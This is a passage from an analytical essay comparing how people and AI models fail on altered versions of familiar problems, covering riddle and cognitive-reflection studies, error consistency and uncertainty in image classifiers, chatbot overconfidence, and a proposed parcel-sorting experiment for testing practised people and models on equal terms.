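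When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving the original were 43% higher, but its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. That reduction in odds would lower a 50% chance of success to about 43%. But memory alone doesn't determine the result, since Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many originals as Claude Opus 4.6 and was more than twice as accurate on the altered riddles.

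The researchers conclude that models, unlike people, choose a strategy by how a problem looks rather than by what it requires. They consider the objection that expecting a trick is rational if nearly every riddle in the training data has one. They reply that, whatever this behaviour is called, the models don't examine the content to see whether a trick is needed.

This reply is hasty, because a model could examine the content and still judge a trick more likely. The form of a question is also evidence. One altered riddle describes a girl holding an open book and reading it, then asks how she is using it. People rarely ask such a question unless there is a catch. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro's result suggests that most altered riddles were worded clearly enough even for a model that remembered many of the originals.

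The contrast with people is less secure. Participants already knew the riddle in only 8 of 600 trials, which the researchers excluded, and people solved only half the original riddles, so most probably had no remembered answer. The experiment therefore compared models that had memorised many of the riddles with people who hadn't. It shows that people can read a new question literally, but it doesn't test what they do when a familiar answer comes to mind.

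Two other conditions differed. People answered six questions in one sitting, so a few trivial ones could teach them not to expect a trick, while the models received each question separately. All nine models ran with extended reasoning switched off. It's unclear whether reasoning would have helped or hurt them, since it made some earlier models worse at puzzles that had become trivial.

### When the tempting answer becomes right

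An older study, *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2024), altered problems from the cognitive reflection test, which psychologists designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In one of the original problems, the number of people infected with a virus doubles every day, and the whole city is infected after 6 days. Asked when half the city was infected, people are tempted to say 3 days, but the right answer is 5. In the altered version, the number rises by the same amount each day, so 3 days is correct.

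The average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, fell from 86.8% on the original growth problems to 12.5% on the altered ones. About half the wrong answers were the correct answers to the original problems. Another set of problems asked for the total cost of two items. In the altered version, two routes shared a stretch of road, so adding their lengths counted that stretch twice. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 1.5%, and 95.9% of the errors came from adding the two numbers, as in the original.

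OpenAI's o1-preview did well when Ma and colleagues changed only the numbers in the growth problems, a change that lowered the accuracy of the other five models. But it solved only 10% of the problems whose underlying principle had changed. It could apply the known method to new numbers but usually did not detect that the method no longer applied. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

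Ma and colleagues compare the models' behaviour to human intuition rather than deliberate reasoning. The virus problem doesn't fit that comparison well. A person who answers intuitively says 3 days, which is wrong for the original problem but right for the altered one. A model that says 5 days has applied a method that people usually need deliberate thought to find. Its error is more like that of the people in Luchins's water jar experiment, who had practised a clever method and kept using it after it stopped working.

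The human comparison was also very small. Five researchers from the same laboratory each solved a different fifth of the problems, so only one person attempted each problem. They wrote out their working. Their accuracy fell by 14% on the problems with overlapping routes and rose on the altered growth problems. None of them had practised the original problems enough for the method to become automatic.

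### Errors on distorted images

Accuracy can hide differences in how two systems fail, as it did with the riddles. For image classifiers, researchers can check whether models and people fail on the same pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced a measure for this in 2020, called error consistency. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the accuracies of two observers, they will both be right or both be wrong by chance on a fraction

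$$p_{\text{exp}} = p_A\,p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

of the images. Error consistency compares this with the fraction on which they actually agree, $p_{\text{obs}}$:

$$\text{EC} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two observers who each classify 90% of the images correctly would agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 91%, their error consistency is 0.5. A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

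Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used this measure to compare people with 31 models on distorted pictures of everyday objects. They also measured whether two observers who were both wrong chose the same wrong label. Blur and noise have no common unit, so the researchers scaled both by how difficult people found them. They converted people's accuracy $a$ into $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$ and calculated how many standard deviations it lay from the average for undistorted pictures. That average was 2.14 (an accuracy of about 89%), and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that lowered accuracy to 75% would score (1.10 − 2.14)/0.28, or −3.7.

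The distortions fell into four groups, from pictures that were hardly harder than the originals to pictures that people could only guess at. In the moderately difficult group, which Xu and colleagues call near-OOD, convolutional networks and models trained on both images and text made more human-like errors than vision transformers did. In the harder, far-OOD group, vision transformers did about as well as the image-and-text models, and convolutional networks fell behind. (The paper's introduction states the order of convolutional networks and transformers the other way round, but its detailed results and abstract agree on this one.)

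No model came close to agreeing with people as much as people agreed with each other. Vision transformers often had high accuracy on the easier pictures but made the least human-like errors there, so a model that matches people's accuracy may still fail on different pictures. However, moderate distortions often led several people to the same wrong label, and some models gave that label too.

These results are only indirect evidence about familiar inputs that have changed, because a distorted picture of a dog still shows a dog. "Near" also depends here on how difficult people find a picture, not on how close it is to the models' training data. A picture can therefore be near for a person but far for a network, which makes it harder to claim that both failed on the same kind of near case.

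### Uncertainty about the same images

Models and people also differ in which images they are uncertain about. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared the uncertainty of eight classifiers with the spread of people's labels on two sets of images. CIFAR-10H has 10,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles, each labelled by 51 people. FER+ has pictures of faces, with up to ten people judging each expression. The rank correlations for single models ranged from 0.24 to 0.55, where 1 would mean that a model's uncertainty and the spread of people's labels ranked the images in the same order.

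For 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images and 33.5% of the faces, all eight models agreed on a label while people disagreed. The first figure probably overstates the problem, because a single dissenting vote out of 51 counts as disagreement. If people chose a wrong label by accident 1% of the time, about 40% of perfectly clear images would show disagreement. The correlations are less sensitive to such accidents and also show a weak relationship.

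Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, tried six ways of estimating a model's uncertainty on three sets of images. The highest correlations with human uncertainty were 0.24, 0.005 and 0.35. They rose to 0.34, 0.09 and 0.47 when the researchers trained the models on the proportions of people who chose each label instead of on a single correct label. Part of the gap between human and model uncertainty therefore seems to come from training on single labels, which don't record people's uncertainty.

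A weak correlation between model and human uncertainty doesn't prove that a model is badly calibrated, because a model that recognises blurry frogs better than people do should be more confident about them. Disagreement among people also differs from one person's doubt, since ten people can each be certain and still split five to five.

Neural networks and people can both become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) trained networks to judge which way striped patterns tilted. They raised the contrast of the patterns, which makes the task easier, but also raised either the patterns' variability or the strength of a competing pattern, which makes it harder. Accuracy stayed at about 70%, but confidence rose. Earlier experiments had found the same effect in people.

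A common explanation for the human effect is that people ignore evidence against their choice when they judge how sure they are, but the networks have no such rule built in. Shekhar and Rahnev found that the changes moved the evidence for the two answers further apart and also made it more variable. If the average and the spread of the logits both double, the same share of answers is right, but confidence is higher. The same process could explain the effect in people, although a similar result doesn't prove a shared cause.

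The networks were also far too confident in absolute terms, with average confidence mostly above 0.9. The bias appeared with simple patterns that had no familiar answer, so both people and networks can become overconfident for reasons other than habit.

### Revising confidence after a task

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Trent Cash and colleagues asked people and chatbots to estimate their scores before and after tasks such as answering trivia questions and identifying sketches. Both tended to be overconfident, and their estimates were about equally accurate overall. But the chatbots didn't consistently improve their estimates after doing the task.

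Gemini was the most extreme case. It predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified more than 14, according to Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a university article about the study. The article adds that only the people appeared able to adjust their expectations.

Even so, people's final estimates weren't always better. Two Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku, were included in two of the five studies and had smaller errors than people both before and after the task. If a model's first estimate is already good, its final estimate can be good without the model learning anything from the task. The researchers collected the data over two years with successive versions of the chatbots, so the results don't describe a single model or the latest ones.

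Revising confidence matters for altered problems because the solver may discover the change only while working. A person who expects an easy puzzle and then struggles has a reason to lower their confidence, but a person or model that follows the old solution without difficulty gets no such signal. Cash and colleagues used ordinary tasks, so their study doesn't show whether people would have an advantage over models on altered problems.

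### What makes a slip different

When Norman arrived home instead of at the fish store, he could recognise the error at once because he still knew where he had meant to go. It is much less clear what a model's own intention would be. The robot that delivers the wrong item violates its user's instruction, and researchers could read the name of the requested object from the policy's internal features. But storing the name is not the same as intending to fetch the object, and those experiments did not show that the policy had planned to fetch the new object and then departed from that plan.

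Some language models make errors that are closer to slips. In the study by Jang and colleagues, a model often stated the altered condition correctly and then solved the original problem, like the people who could state a new rule but didn't follow it. One could test how far the resemblance goes by asking the model afterwards whether its answer fits the condition it had stated. If it corrected itself without new information, it would have had what it needed to notice the error.

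People can often catch a slip partway through, for example by noticing that they are reaching for the wrong jar and stopping before they put it in the basket. A robot policy also has many chances to change course, because it receives new camera images throughout an attempt. Yet when the instruction named a new object, GR00T N1.7 usually still completed the original task.

Slips are also intermittent. A driver who sometimes misses the turn for the fish store usually takes it. But in RoR-Bench, o1 failed all five attempts at more than half of the altered problems. An error that recurs on nearly every attempt is more like a wrong belief or method than a lapse in attention.

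Haste and distraction contribute to many human slips, but the robots had nothing to distract them and the language models had no deadline. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to extra time is longer reasoning, which helped on some altered problems and hurt on others. If haste alone caused the models' errors, longer reasoning should have reduced them more reliably.

Because of these differences, the doctor who mistakes meningitis for flu is a better comparison than the drive home. A doctor can make that error without being distracted or forgetting a plan.

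### Testing practised people and models on equal terms

The simplest fair test would repeat *The Riddle Riddle* with two groups of people, one of which had first learned the 30 original riddles well enough to answer them without hesitation. A day later, both groups would answer a mix of original and altered riddles, with no one seeing both versions of the same riddle. The models would answer the same questions in the same order within a single conversation, once with extended reasoning and once without. If habit affects people the way it affects models, the practised group should do worse on the altered riddles than the other group.

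This test can't control for how often a model saw each riddle in training. A new task would solve that problem. Suppose people and models learn to sort parcels into four chutes by a large symbol on the label. The label also has a small stripe, which is normally blue. A red stripe means the parcel goes into the opposite chute. Both groups get the full rule at the start, but 99 of every 100 practice parcels have a blue stripe. Asking about the rule before and after the test would show whether an error came from not knowing it.

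Practice should continue until people and models sort blue-striped parcels equally well, because a model may need many more examples than a person. A control group would practise with equal numbers of red and blue stripes, to show how hard red-striped parcels are to sort when no habit has formed. In the main group, only 20 of every 2,000 parcels would have red stripes. One person would take 100 minutes to sort 2,000 parcels at three seconds each, so the experiment would need perhaps 100 people to collect 2,000 responses to red stripes.

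The test would then vary three things:

1. The stripe is either clear or so smudged that its colour is only weak evidence.
2. The researchers either say nothing about the next parcels or announce, truthfully, that half of them have red stripes.
3. People answer either within half a second or without a limit, and some have to remember a list of digits at the same time. Models answer either at once or after reasoning, and some receive an unrelated second task in the same prompt.

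The third comparison is only approximate, because a page of written reasoning from a model differs from a few extra seconds of thought by a person. The comparison can still show whether haste and distraction change the errors of models and people in the same direction.

Comparing confidence in people and models requires more than one measure. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* describes both people and language models as overconfident when they give percentages, but adds that models may also fail to communicate uncertainty they have. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) distinguishes stated confidence from implicit measures such as waiting time. Rats wait longer for a reward when they are more likely to have chosen correctly. In the parcel task, people could state a percentage and also place a bet.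 For models, researchers could record the stated percentage, the probability of the chosen answer and how often repeated attempts agree. Both people and models would then get a chance to change their answers, without being told whether those answers were right.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern. If a smudged stripe, judged by the smudge alone, is ten times as likely to be red as blue, someone making a reasonable inference should be about 91% confident in the usual chute. That confidence should fall to 9% after the announcement that half the stripes are red. Someone who ignores the stripe should stay at 99% before the announcement, even when the stripe is clearly red. Slips should become more common when people are hurried or distracted, and people should often correct them when given the chance. People following a mistaken rule should make the same confident error even with plenty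 of time, and should not correct it afterwards.

A model might also report that the stripe is red, choose the usual chute anyway, and correct itself when asked to check. That would be the closest match to a human slip, even if it was still unclear whether the model had intended anything.
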